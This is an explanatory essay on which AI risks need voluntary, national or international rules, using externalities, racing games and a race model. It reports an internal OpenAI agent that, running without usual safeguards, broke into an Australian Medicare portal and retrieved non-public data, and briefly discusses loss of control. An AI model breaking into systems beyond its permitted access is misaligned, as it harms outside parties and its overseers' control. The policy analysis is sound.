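# Which AI risks need binding government rules, and how races defeat restraint by one party

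## What makes a rule binding, and why restraint can be costly

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, standards and company policies that people use to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it now concerns general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can write, program, do research and operate a computer with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few exist in late 2026. Three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind.

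Any of these companies could slow down or spend more on safety now, but it would bear the cost itself while its rivals could carry on as before. Much of the argument over AI rules is about who must accept a limit and who else must accept it at the same time.

### From one company's choice to a treaty

Unilateral restraint means one company or country slows down or accepts a disadvantage for the sake of safety, while its rivals remain free not to. It can happen quickly because nobody else has to agree. It is also easy to undo, since a company that delays a release can change its mind a month later.

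A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that carries no legal penalty if broken. The United States has relied heavily on such promises. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies agreed with the Biden administration on "voluntary safeguards" that included security testing, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The White House accord of September 2026 is also a set of voluntary promises.

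National law binds every company within a state's jurisdiction, including those that would never have made a voluntary commitment. The European Union's AI Act is legally binding in the same way and carries fines. China also has binding rules, including a 2023 regulation on chatbots and other generative AI, but the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that Chinese policymakers had already relaxed some rules and their enforcement for fear of stifling the industry. A national law can also have effects abroad. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists two ways this can happen, through export controls on AI chips and through the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread to other jurisdictions. However, a foreign developer that can do without the chips or the market has little reason to comply.

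International agreements are made between states and may or may not be legally binding. States sometimes prefer a declaration to a treaty because it is easier to reach. The Carnegie Endowment expected early progress on AI to come mostly from non-binding agreements, since treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. Non-binding norms are harder to enforce than law, but *International AI Institutions* notes that they can still carry force and win adoption. A treaty normally constrains a private company only if a government applies it at home, usually through national law.

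### Duty, detection and cost

A fully binding rule is a duty set by national law or by an agreement between states, with a way to detect breaches and a penalty for committing them. For example, a legal cap on a pollutant sets a numerical limit, so a factory owner knows what it forbids. Inspectors can measure the factory's emissions, and a court can fine the owner for any excess. If the law asked only for "reasonable" emissions, inspectors would have nothing to compare their measurements with. A duty to develop AI "responsibly" likewise sets no standard that inspectors could check.

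Legal force is distinct from enforcement. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) grade international rules on three scales. Obligation is how strongly a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply it. The scheme deliberately leaves out whether states comply, because if compliance were part of the definition, nobody could test whether legal force improves it.

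The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is, on these scales, legally binding and quite precise. Its parties delegated almost no legal authority, so they have to monitor one another and respond to breaches themselves. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty, so the wording alone tells a reader little about how much an agreement will constrain anyone.

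A treaty can be legally binding without being enforced, and such treaties have a poor record. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise their review of 224 studies of treaties' effects. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security mostly had no measurable effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest one possible reason is that repressive governments gain diplomatic credit for signing treaties and face few consequences for ignoring them.

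Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body, were the only design choice that looked promising. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency had no association with better results, which suggests that detecting violations achieves little without consequences. These results average over very different treaties, and states choose which ones to join, so they cannot establish that adding sanctions to a weak treaty would make it effective. The studies also found larger effects when a treaty was signed than when it came into legal force, so some of its influence may come from the negotiation itself.

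A promise with no legal force of its own can still be expensive to break. Customers may leave, and a large customer may be able to sue if its contract includes the promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also use consumer-protection law against a company that deceives consumers about its practices. But a company that openly withdraws its promise before changing its conduct may have deceived no one, so this kind of enforcement does more to keep companies truthful than to restrain them.

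### Harm that falls on other people

A company may spend too little on safety even if it has no rivals. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that decisions to produce, consume or invest often affect people who had no part in them. Economists call these harms or benefits externalities, and large ones are among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a June 2026 incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare,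 the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message the following afternoon.

Australia did much of the cleanup. Analysts worked overnight to investigate the flaw, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Officials also closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first dated the breach to 18 July; the tabled documents give the June date.) The direct harm was small. The government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard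 Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". Still, no Australian had a say in the decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards. An inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and a prosecution would be one way to make the company bear part of the cost.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms deploy AI, compares a firm's expected loss from a breach with society's. If a breach has probability *p* and would cost the firm *L*, the firm expects to lose *p* × *L*. Society expects to lose (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *e* is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of the firm's own loss. Suppose the probability is 10 percent, the firm would lose $10 million, and outsiders would lose twice as much, so *e* is 2. The firm then expects to lose $1 million and society $3 million. A $2 million safeguard that removed the risk would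 be worth buying for society, but with no rule and no liability, a firm that considers only its own losses would not buy it.

Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value its investment creates for others. However, competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Competition can therefore favour safety, at least where firms can compete on it.

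### Racing as a game

Rivalry discourages safety work when that work takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, and countries may face a similar choice. In a simple model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do.

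| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | Both get the reward | A gets the sucker payoff, B the temptation |
| **A races** | A gets the temptation, B the sucker payoff | Both get the punishment |

The four payoffs have standard names, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that their order determines which kind of game the players are in. The difference is easier to see with numbers from 4, a player's best result, to 1, the worst.

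| Payoff | What happened | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | I raced, the other held back | 4 | 3 |
| Reward | Both held back | 3 | 4 |
| Punishment | Both raced | 2 | 2 |
| Sucker | I held back, the other raced | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for racing. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each. They would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent.

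In the stag hunt, the 3 and the 4 are swapped. The story comes from a passage in Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If A is sure that B will hold back, A now prefers to hold back too, because holding back gives A 4 and racing gives A 3. If A expects B to race, A races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

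In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help, because A would gain by racing even if A knew for certain that B would hold back. A penalty can change A's choice. If the payoffs are sums of money and a regulator fines anyone who races 2, racing pays 2 against a restrained rival and 0 against a racing one. Restraint still pays 3 and 1, so it is better in both cases. Any fine above 1 is enough if the regulator catches every breach. If it catches half of them, the fine must exceed 2, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 10. Even a large fine can therefore fail to deter racing if the regulator catches too few breaches.

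The fine must also apply to both players. Suppose A's government fines A for racing, but nobody fines B. A then holds back while B races, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. Without the rule, A would have gotten 2.

Players in a stag hunt have little need of fines, but each needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. With the numbers in the table, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A needs more confidence when it would lose more by holding back alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter left alone with the stag gets nothing. A hunter must therefore be more than 75 percent sure of the other before joining in. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a study of states that have no authority above them, identifies this fear of exploitation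 as the strongest force against cooperation. A state can wait to see what its rival does only if it could survive the rival's cheating. Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, helps by replacing guesswork about the rival with evidence.

Whether it is safe to go first also depends on the game. In a stag hunt, if one side visibly holds back, the other does best to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, the second mover gets its best result by not holding back, which leaves the first with the worst result. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two farmers in this position. Each needs the other's help with a harvest, but their crops ripen a day apart. Neither expects the other to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their crops. Repetition can change this, because a player who expects to meet the same rival many times, with no known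 last round, has a reason to keep that rival's cooperation.

It is often hard to tell which game a real rivalry resembles. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, recommended building after comparing three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build, which would cost a good deal and leave Britain no better off. He left out the case in which neither builds, and the value of that case determines whether the rivalry is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. For AI, the answer depends on how much a developer or a state expects to gain from a lead, and people disagree about that.

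Some forms of restraint work only if everyone takes part, as when a single polluter can spoil a lake. Each additional player then makes it harder to be sure that all will hold back. If each of a developer's rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back and decides independently, the chance that all of them do so falls from 90 percent with one rival to 59 percent with five.

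## Which AI risks need which level of rule

Most AI risks can be reduced without every developer holding back. A company whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers can fix it whatever its rivals do. But one company's safeguards do little to stop somebody using a model to design a virus if another company offers an equally capable model without them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments waste time if they negotiate over measures that single organisations could take alone, or if they press single companies to fix problems that need international coordination.

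Five questions help to match a risk to a rule:

1. Does the harm fall on the developer and its customers, or on outsiders?
2. Is the total risk the sum of what everyone does, does the least careful actor set it, or can one actor remove it?
3. Does precaution cost a company or a state its competitive position?
4. Can anyone undo the harm or compensate for it?
5. Can the activity move abroad?

Markets and liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused) are enough when customers bear most of the harm and money can compensate for it. National law is necessary when people other than customers bear the harm or when competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, and it is sufficient if the state can enforce it against the people responsible. An international agreement is necessary when a grave harm can start in one country and affect another, and no state can reduce the risk enough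 alone.

### Who bears the harm, and whether money can repair it

Customers who buy a bad product can stop paying for it, and they know whom to sue. Outsiders harmed by the product have no payment to withhold, but liability can still work for them if they can identify the company responsible and it has the money to pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of liability for AI harms that cross borders, finds that private market solutions have historically worked best for less complex risks. It calls purely national responses "structurally inadequate" for cross-border harms, which at the extreme include a conflict that an AI-enabled military system starts or escalates on its own.

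Liability also applies only after the harm is done. Courts cannot compensate people who have died, and they cannot make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage. Even if every victim wins in court, the developer can pay for only a tenth of the damage, so it has less incentive to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap, but the largest harms need rules that take effect before anything goes wrong.

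Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous reasoning and may revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks. They gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In aviation and medicine, too, the most vulnerable people are not the ones most responsible for reducing the risks, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on manufacturers. In AI, such mechanisms are new or missing.

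### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A low risk of catastrophe is what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to achieve it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Each party is therefore tempted to free-ride, leaving the effort to others. The strength of this temptation depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

The result may equal the sum of all contributions, the smallest of them or the largest. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each. The climate responds to the sum of all countries' emissions. Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest link, because the disease had to disappear from every country. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid on course for the Earth would depend on the single best shot, so one country could do it for everybody,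 and would have good reason to even if nobody else paid.

In theory, free-riding should be least common with a weakest link, because a party that cuts its own effort immediately lowers the result, and other people's work cannot make up for it. It should be most common with a best shot, where everyone would like somebody else to make the one effort that counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three types in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

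Weakest-link problems therefore often resemble a stag hunt, while sums are usually closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that when one country cuts its pollution, others may respond by cutting less. He counts defence against a biological attack as a weakest link, because a pathogen that escapes in any country threatens all the others. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own prevention and cannot rely on others to stop an attack, so he expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

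AI safety has elements of all three types, according to Blomquist and colleagues. Common testing standards need broad participation, unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, and one laboratory could discover a safety technique that all the others then use. Such a discovery needs no agreement, but the technique protects nobody until developers adopt it, and they may not if it makes their models slower or more expensive. Many safety advances also make models more capable, so a company or state that sees a competitive advantage in one has a reason to keep it secret.

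How efforts combine also affects who must take part. Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter for the climate, so an agreement on emissions can do without them. Likewise, if the danger is the sum of what frontier developers do, the United States and China could deal with most of it. For a weakest-link risk, every state that has a capable developer must take part. Barrett cautions that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods, because they require universal participation. Full participation is still conceivable for AI because so few companies can build frontier models. It becomes less conceivable each time a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, since nobody can take the copies back.

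### Five developers and one shared catastrophe

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including the developers. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4 percent, which leaves a total yearly risk of about 9.6 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real ones.

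| Who takes more care | Calculation | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| One developer halves its risk | 1 − 0.99 × 0.98⁴ | 8.7% |
| One developer stops work entirely | 1 − 0.98⁴ | 7.8% |
| Three developers in one country halve their risks | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.98² | 6.8% |
| All five halve their risks | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |

A developer that halves its own risk pays the whole cost and lowers the total by less than one percentage point. Even if it closed down, the total would stay well above 4.9 percent. A national law covering three of the five developers would lower the total by 2.8 points, compared with 4.7 points for a rule covering all five, so national law can be well worth having even where it is not sufficient.

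Competition can also erase the gain from one developer's care. If that developer loses customers and staff to its four rivals, and the extra work raises each rival's risk from 2 to 2.25 percent, the total risk returns to 9.6 percent.

AI developers differ in how careful they are. Suppose four developers each carry a risk of 0.5 percent and a fifth carries 10 percent, for a combined risk of 11.8 percent. If the four careful developers halve their risks, the combined risk falls only to 10.9 percent. If the fifth halves its risk instead, the combined risk falls to 6.9 percent. When risks are this unequal, the total depends mostly on the least careful developer, so a voluntary scheme that attracts only careful companies would leave most of the risk in place.

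An annual risk of 4.9 percent is still too high. Over ten years it amounts to a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 64 percent if nobody takes more care.

### Competition and relocation

Whether a developer falls behind by taking precautions depends partly on what customers can see. They notice when a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, so reliability can win business, but they don't notice when a model becomes less likely to help a terrorist. Saeri and colleagues give two examples of precautions that burden the developer while the benefit goes to society: restricting dangerous capabilities, and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from thieves. Their experts ranked competitive dynamics itself among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and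 a 7 percent chance if companies and governments took pragmatic measures.

A strict national rule can push an activity abroad, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Barrett describes the same effect for pollution, where countries that cut emissions raise their own industry's costs and production shifts to countries that have not made cuts. Governments may then loosen their rules to attract business. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an earlier warning of such a race to the bottom in AI, but concludes that deregulation fails to bring the security benefits its supporters expect.

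Moving abroad to avoid rules matters less when people use the AI system locally. An employer can buy a hiring tool from a foreign supplier, but national law still applies to the employer and the applicants. Training and research are easier to move, because a company can do them wherever it has enough chips and electricity. Even so, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), coordination can leave room for different national regulations as long as it deals with the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

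### Eight risks sorted by level

| Risk | Who bears the harm | Whose care counts | Competitive cost of care | Can anyone undo or compensate it? | Can it move abroad? | Lowest sufficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable products | Mostly customers | Each supplier's own | Low | Usually | Yes, but sellers answer where they sell | Market and liability |
| Biased hiring tools | Job applicants | Each supplier's and employer's own | Low | Partly | The supplier can, the jobs cannot | National law |
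| Chatbots used by children | Children and families | Each provider's own | Moderate | Often not | The provider can, the children stay | National law |
| Cyber misuse | Outsiders in any country | The least careful provider's, and every defender's | Moderate | Mostly | Yes | National law (disputed) |
| Help with biological weapons | Anyone | The least careful provider's | Moderate | No | Yes | International agreement (disputed) |
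| Loss of control | Anyone | The sum across frontier developers | High | Possibly not | Yes | International agreement (disputed) |
| Fully automated AI research | Anyone, by worsening other risks | The sum across frontier developers | Very high | Possibly not | Yes | International agreement (disputed) |
| Military AI | Soldiers and civilians | Every rival state's | Very high | No | Rivals develop their own | International agreement |

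An accounting assistant that makes arithmetic errors mostly hurts the firm that uses it, and that firm can cancel the contract, claim damages or buy something better. National safety rules fit better when similar errors hurt someone other than the buyer, such as the patients of a hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic tool.

An employer may be quite satisfied with an AI hiring tool that rejects good applicants from one group, because the employer never learns whom it missed. Applicants rarely know why they were rejected, so few can sue. A national law can require employers to test their tools, and foreign rivals cannot undermine it because the jobs stay in the country.

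Children use chatbots but cannot judge them as an adult buyer would, and money cannot make up for a serious injury to a child. A provider that limits how children use its chatbot may lose them to one that does not, which is a reason to bind every provider in the market. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal that would require frontier developers to test their models, leaves child safety and consumer protection to the US states. Leaving child safety to the states makes sense if a weak rule in one state does little to endanger children in another.

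The right level of rule for cyber misuse is in dispute. Attackers can work from abroad with a foreign model, so what they can get depends on the least careful provider. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that preventing AI-enabled attacks requires international cooperation on norms and enforcement. But victims can repair most of the damage, and software makers and the organisations under attack handle much of the defence. National duties to secure critical systems and keep the most capable models away from criminals could therefore reduce the risk considerably without a treaty. The case for an international agreement is strongest for attacks on power grids or nuclear command systems, where the damage may be beyond repair.

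Nobody can undo a pandemic, and one capable model without safeguards makes other developers' safeguards nearly useless. But states' interests are closer on biological misuse than on most AI risks, since no government gains when terrorists get help with a weapon. Precaution has a drawback, because the same capabilities speed up drug discovery, but it does not require a developer to give up its general lead. An agreement would therefore look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the existing conventions on biological and chemical weapons as relevant experience for cooperation against both misuse and loss of control.

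Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Each frontier developer adds to the total risk, and one that spends extra months on testing can fall behind in a race. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on large groups of interacting AI agents, favours international coordination partly so that misaligned agents (those with goals their developers did not intend) have no safe havens. Some researchers doubt that the danger is real. Even someone who accepts the danger could argue that US law would deal with most of it, because the strongest developers are American. That argument holds while Chinese developers are behind but weakens as they catch up.

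In fully automated AI research, AI systems would develop their successors without human researchers. Anthropic lists automated research as a risk because it could amplify biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The main attraction of automation is speed, so a developer that keeps people in charge of each step gives up the advantage its rivals seek. The work also happens inside the company, so a law that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover it. A national law could also cover internal use, but if automation brings the advantage developers hope for, few governments would want to restrict it alone.

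A country's laws on military AI cannot bind a rival's army, and the government that would enforce them at home also buys the weapons. A state may still restrain its own forces, for instance because an unreliable weapon endangers the soldiers who use it, but only an agreement can limit what both sides deploy. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* devotes a chapter to mutual restraint, or agreement on what states ought not to do. People disagree less about which level of rule military AI needs than about whether rivals could ever reach an agreement.

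### Defence as a substitute for agreement

Better defences might make agreements between rivals unnecessary. A vaccine or a software fix protects against attackers whichever model they use, including models that no treaty covers, and a country can invest in defence without other countries' consent. To defend against biological attacks, Anthropic recommends that governments support DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous requests. It also recommends early detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and ways to suppress airborne transmission.

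Stockpiles avoid the coordination problem because a country keeps the benefit of its own masks. Screening DNA orders doesn't avoid it, because a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another. The least careful supplier therefore sets the level of protection, just as the least careful AI developer does. Screening moves the need for a common rule from AI developers to DNA suppliers. That may still be progress, since checking orders probably costs a supplier far less than slowing down would cost a frontier developer.

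Defence looks more promising in cybersecurity. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. When a software maker fixes such a flaw, the fix is available to users in every country, which makes it a best-shot public good. But users still have to install it, and critical infrastructure often runs on old systems that are hard to update.

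For loss of control, Anthropic acknowledges that the defensive agenda is "less developed". Ideas so far include detecting AI systems that act outside their developers' control and building the means to contain them or shut them down. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study expected considerable danger to remain even from weapons and cyberattacks, where defences are further along. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21 percent under business as usual and 12 percent with pragmatic mitigations. The study described those mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different measures, and the 12 percent does not measure what a determined programme of defence could do. Defence could reduce what an agreement has to achieve, but the gaps in DNA screening alone are a reason to keep working on one.

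### AI as an ordinary product

Some sceptics think nearly all AI risk is ordinary product risk, which courts and existing regulators already know how to handle. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, took a similar position in June 2026. It disputes that self-improving AI systems will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. It also notes that the software flaws Anthropic's models can find are a problem for every software user, not only for governments.

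Domestic law can deal with faulty products, biased hiring tools and unsafe chatbots for children. But aircraft and medicines are products too, and governments set standards for them before they reach the public. Product law is also designed for products, and the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 was running internally for the company's own research. The Internet Governance Project itself sees the militarisation of AI as the real risk, and product liability does nothing to contain that.

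Much of the remaining disagreement is about probability. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. These figures are averages of opinion, and the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since $100 billion in financial losses was enough. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Someone who believes the lower figures could accept every row of the table and still think a treaty isn't worthwhile. If each of five developers carried a yearly risk of 0.002 percent, the total would be 0.01 percent, and an agreement that halved it would reduce the yearly risk by only 0.005 percentage points.

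### A ban on superintelligence

Others think only a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every task, is enough. The Superintelligence Statement, a 2025 open letter, calls for such a prohibition. The five-developer example supports their case that racing more carefully is not enough, because halving every developer's risk in that example still leaves a 39 percent chance of catastrophe over a decade.

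*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals, most of which set limits by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One proposal would ban every model above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Another would prohibit models that pose an "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. A ban by compute is more practical because compute is a physical resource that inspectors can detect and measure, whereas nobody can yet certify that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its own tests could not do so.

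It is far from clear where the line should be. The proposals in the review would start regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. This kind of uncertainty also makes agreements harder to sustain. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) discusses an experiment in which six players received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, each had a 90 percent chance of losing it. If everyone paid €2 a round, each player was certain to keep €20, while if no one paid, each could expect €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

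Barrett attributes the failures mainly to a rule that barred the players from communicating. When countries know exactly where the threshold lies and catastrophe would cost far more than avoiding it, a treaty can easily coordinate them, because no country wants to be the one whose withdrawal brings on disaster. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination normally collapses, because one country's restraint only slightly improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe and each country is tempted to leave restraint to the others. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference.

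Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people could lose control of it. A treaty can still set a precise limit, but a state that slightly exceeds it may suffer no harm. Other states would then have to punish the violation, whereas a known danger would deter states by itself. The Internet Governance Project doubts that other states could do this. It argues that a moratorium would need every government and computer firm to comply, that no one could enforce it against a large power, and that it would involve worldwide surveillance of computing. These difficulties are serious, but weaker treaties would face many of them too, since they also depend on verification.

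A ban on superintelligence would not address hiring tools or the misuse of existing models, so other rules are needed too. A ban is the lowest level of rule sufficient to prevent loss of control if developers cannot learn to make superintelligence safe before they build it. If they can, binding standards for testing and security might be enough, and states would probably accept those more readily.

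### Risks that the United States and China both name

An agreement also requires governments to recognise the same danger. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, finds four concerns that recur in the policies of the major powers:

- cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems
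- help with biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a large scale
- highly autonomous AI systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control

Loss of control is the most debated of the four, but it appears in national threat assessments. For China, the commentary cites a framework from the standards committee TC260 that has a separate tier for the most advanced systems, and the Shanghai AI Lab, which requires tests for extreme risks before release. For the United States, its evidence includes a June 2026 executive order and a California law. The order covers voluntary pre-release access to frontier models and focuses on cybersecurity, while the law requires companies to report loss-of-control incidents. These are separate domestic measures, and none creates an obligation between the two countries.

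Officials have gone less far. In May 2026, according to the GCSP commentary, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep frontier models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Neither government would have to slow its own developers under such a protocol, which makes it one of the easier agreements to reach. The four shared concerns leave out fully automated AI research and include military AI mainly through the threat to nuclear command. A state would give up the most by showing restraint on these two risks.

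## How competition punishes a company that slows down alone

If a careful developer falls behind and a rival builds the most powerful system, the rival's precautions matter more than those of the company that waited. People disagree about how large the penalty is for slowing down alone. In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, the penalty depends mainly on how far ahead the careful company is. OpenAI's decision to slow down in the summer of 2026 offers some real-world evidence.

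### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety slows the team by one unit. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

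After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 0.4, a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

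Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ, because it starts that far behind. Winning this way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

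(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or complete safety if its lead, Δ, is at least *e*. When *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 percent chance.

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.1 and chooses complete safety on its own. The second team can now win with a safety level just under 0.9, which is worth almost 0.9 to it, whereas staying behind is worth 0.5. The leader would then get only about 0.45, so it does better to cut its own precautions and retake the lead. The two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.2, where its expected payoff is 0.2 and the second team's is 0.1. If both had kept to complete safety, the leader would still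 have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the second team.

### More teams and more information

The average danger also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and *e* is again 0.5, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
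|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

With more teams, the best two are usually closer in capability, so the leader has less room for caution. The one exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

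Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that cannot tell when a rival is close behind does not know when to cut its precautions. This could be a reason for companies to say less about how capable their unreleased models are. The finding does not count against checking a rival's precautions, since the race model includes no way for one team to hold another to a promise.

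Companies can also try to lower *e*. Bova and colleagues add a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing the race less bad. If the companies pledged half and valued the donations as much as their own profits, *e* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and a lead of 0.1 would allow a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

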